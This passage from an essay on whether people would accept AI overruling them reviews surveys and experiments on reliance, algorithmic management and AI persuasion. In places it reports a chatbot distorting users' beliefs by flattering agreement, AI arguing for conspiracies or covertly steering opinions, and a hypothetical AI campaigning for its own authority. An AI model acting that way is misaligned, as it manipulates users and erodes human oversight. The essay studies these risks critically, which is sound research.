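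This is some evidence that people are handing more of their judgement to AI, but not that they would accept being overruled by it. When Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing with them. Someone who is pleased when Claude says they should leave their partner might stop asking for its advice if it disagreed with them.

Sharma and colleagues also distinguish deference from disempowerment. Adults sometimes choose to defer to others, as patients do to doctors, and this is a problem only if it leaves them with false beliefs, values that aren't their own, or actions that don't reflect what they care about.

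### Agents that ask first

People become more cautious when AI can act as well as talk. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports on the sixth round of the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, which asked more than a thousand people about AI agents. About eight in ten preferred agents that ask permission in high-stakes matters, such as handling money or suggesting medical actions, even if asking makes them slower. Almost nobody had let an AI handle their finances.

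People who use AI frequently still seem to want a human in charge. Among people who used AI for work every day, 94 per cent wanted a person to step in when it made a mistake. But this is a modest demand, and even someone who supports rule by AI could agree with it.

According to the Collective Intelligence Project, the share of people who think AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives has held steady at about 38 per cent in every survey round. If growing use of AI were quickly changing people's views on who should govern, this share should be rising.

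### Working for an algorithm

People who use AI a lot may have liked it to begin with, so comparing them with other people can't show whether using AI changes attitudes. A field experiment with American workers avoided this problem by randomly choosing which of them an algorithm would manage.

The researchers recruited workers on Mechanical Turk in February 2023. They first asked how much the workers supported letting algorithms instead of humans make public decisions, such as who gets parole or food stamps and where the police should patrol. They then described two short jobs, cataloguing texts for $1 and rating comments for $3, and said the second suited people who were good at "seeing the bigger picture".

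Three days later, the workers were told which job they had got and whether an algorithm or a named member of staff had chosen them for it. Chance determined both, and everyone did the same work. Four to seven days after that, what looked like an unrelated employer asked again for their views on public decisions, and 1,502 workers completed this last survey.

Having an algorithmic boss made no detectable difference to workers' support for algorithms in government, whether the algorithm had given them the better job or the worse one. In the last survey, 73 per cent of those with an algorithmic boss correctly remembered having one. Workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied with their assignment than those with a human boss, and put less effort into the job. One complained that an algorithm didn't know them personally.

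Unlike experience, information changed workers' opinions. Their job was to read eight expert comments. Some workers read mostly about the benefits of AI, others mostly about its risks, and the rest about fashion. Days later, those who had read about the benefits were 12 percentage points more likely than the fashion group to support letting an algorithm decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building. Those who had read about the risks were 8 points less likely. Even workers who had been sceptical of AI became more favourable after reading about its benefits. But the comments had little effect on views about parole and other punishments, where algorithms had the least support from the start.

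This is the best evidence so far on whether experience changes attitudes, and it counts against the idea that people will accept AI authority simply by getting used to it. But the test was small. The workers experienced a single decision about a few minutes' work, with $2 at stake, and only 15 per cent of them were familiar with ChatGPT. Years under an algorithm that set their hours and pay might affect them differently. The algorithm was also used on the employer's behalf and was not presented as a judge of what was good for the workers.

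### Why acceptance and worry can grow together

Experiments suggest that people's reluctance to accept AI is small and shrinking. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 effect sizes from studies with over 119,000 participants. On average, people were slightly less willing to accept AI than a human doing the same task (d = −0.15), which is close to the mild aversion that Zehnle and colleagues found. After adjusting for other differences between the studies, Li and colleagues found that acceptance rose by 0.02 with each year of publication. At that rate, a gap of 0.15 would close in seven and a half years.

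Acceptance was 0.335 lower when AI carried out a task itself instead of only giving advice. At the same rate of change, 0.02 a year, it would take almost 17 years to offset that difference. This calculation only compares the sizes of the effects, because the trend comes from different studies of different tasks and may not continue. Still, it suggests that if people gradually warm to AI, they could welcome it as an adviser long before they accept it in charge.

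With the same adjustments, acceptance of AI in these experiments was also 0.27 lower when researchers measured behavior rather than attitudes, although the unadjusted averages hardly differed. That seems to contradict the high rate at which people follow chatbots' advice. One likely reason for the difference is that these experiments compared AI with a human, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a rash at midnight may have nobody else to ask. People can therefore use AI far more without coming to prefer it to a human.

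Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent in 2025, according to the Pew Research Center. The two trends are compatible because Li and colleagues measured whether people accept AI for a particular task, while Pew asked about its spread through everyone's life.

Improvements in AI can increase both its use and people's concern about it. A translator might start using AI for first drafts because it has become good enough and clients now expect lower prices, and for the same reasons begin to worry about having any work in five years. People can also be comfortable with their own use of AI but worry about everyone else's. Rising use is therefore weak evidence that people want AI to have more power, and they may keep using it even as they grow more concerned.

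### Relying on AI and agreeing to be overruled

People usually come to rely on AI in small, reversible steps, but agreeing to be overruled is a single step that removes later choices. Someone who has let an app plan their meals for two years can still order a pizza. If they give the app the power to cancel the order, they accept a kind of control they never tried in those two years.

Reliance can nevertheless become hard to give up. The most dependent users in the Claude study said they couldn't make decisions or get through the day without Claude, and were distressed at the thought of losing access. Losing a skill isn't always harmful. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who navigate by satellite lose nothing important if they can no longer navigate by the stars. Losing the ability to tell when an AI is wrong about one's own life is more serious, because people need that ability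 to refuse its advice.

People could therefore gradually come to let AI settle most questions in practice, even though few ever agreed that it should overrule them. This could happen without any rise in support for benevolent AI paternalism. A government that then tried to make the arrangement official might meet less resistance than today's polls suggest, since many people would notice little change. Or it might meet just as much, if people rely on AI only because they believe they can stop.

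### Could AI persuade people to accept its authority?

AI might also win support by arguing for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three, AI models and humans tried to change participants' minds about British policies through text conversations. The humans included world champion debaters and professional canvassers, and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth, AI and canvassers tried to get people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

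The table shows their effects compared with a conversation about something unrelated. Opinions are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What changed | AI | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion straight after the conversation | 12.9 points | 7.3 points |
| Opinion 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 points | 0.4 points (could be chance) |
| Donation straight after the conversation | 21p | 7p |
| New donation about 4.5 months later | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

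AI seems to have won mainly by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

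People may also resist an AI's arguments less than a person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which every participant talked to an AI about a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had described AI as unable to really hold an opinion or change it, so participants probably saw little point in arguing. If the same happens when people talk to an AI about AI's own power, they might drop their objections without getting answers to them.

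Persuasion works much less well when people haven't agreed to listen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to use different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot quietly argued against its user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Chatbots can't force people into such conversations, so the researchers think ordinary experiments exaggerate the danger to democracy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in real life.

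These results concern ordinary policies, and people may hold firmer views on whether a machine should overrule them. The field experiment with workers suggests this, since reading about AI's benefits hardly changed their opinions on parole. A campaign run by AI in favor of AI rule would probably have the most effect on people who were willing to listen and had no strong opinion.

### What persuaded consent would be worth

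Public support for handing decisions to AI can be legitimate even if an AI argued for it. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. If an AI gave people accurate reasons for letting it overrule them, and they still agreed after hearing the other side, their consent would be as good as consent to a human's proposal.

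People can't easily tell when an AI is misleading them, and may even trust it more afterwards. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with Americans who were unsure about it. Participants who heard the AI argue for the theory reported more trust in AI than those who heard it argue against the theory. A rise in trust after a conversation with an AI is therefore not evidence that the AI deserves it. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs, which is a reason to let opponents reply before votes are counted.

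An AI that argues for its own authority has an interest in the outcome. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling participants about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues in the study. If support for AI rule also fell once people learned that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, some of that support would have depended on their not knowing.

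Some people may object to the campaign itself, whatever its message. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion measures how far a message changes people's attitudes, without asking whether they consider this kind of outreach legitimate. People who had agreed to be overruled might withdraw their support if they felt it was wrong to use AI to get it.

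Even if the AI is honest, the timing of a vote on its authority matters. Suppose 10 per cent of a country would let an AI overrule them, and persuasive conversations raise this to 30 per cent. If the increase faded as fast as the opinion changes in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 15 per cent of it would remain after several months (1.9 / 12.9). Support would then be 13 per cent (10 + 0.15 × 20). In a vote held straight after the conversations, the 17 per cent who later changed their minds would be counted as having consented, and if the AI's authority were hard to revoke, they would remain under it.
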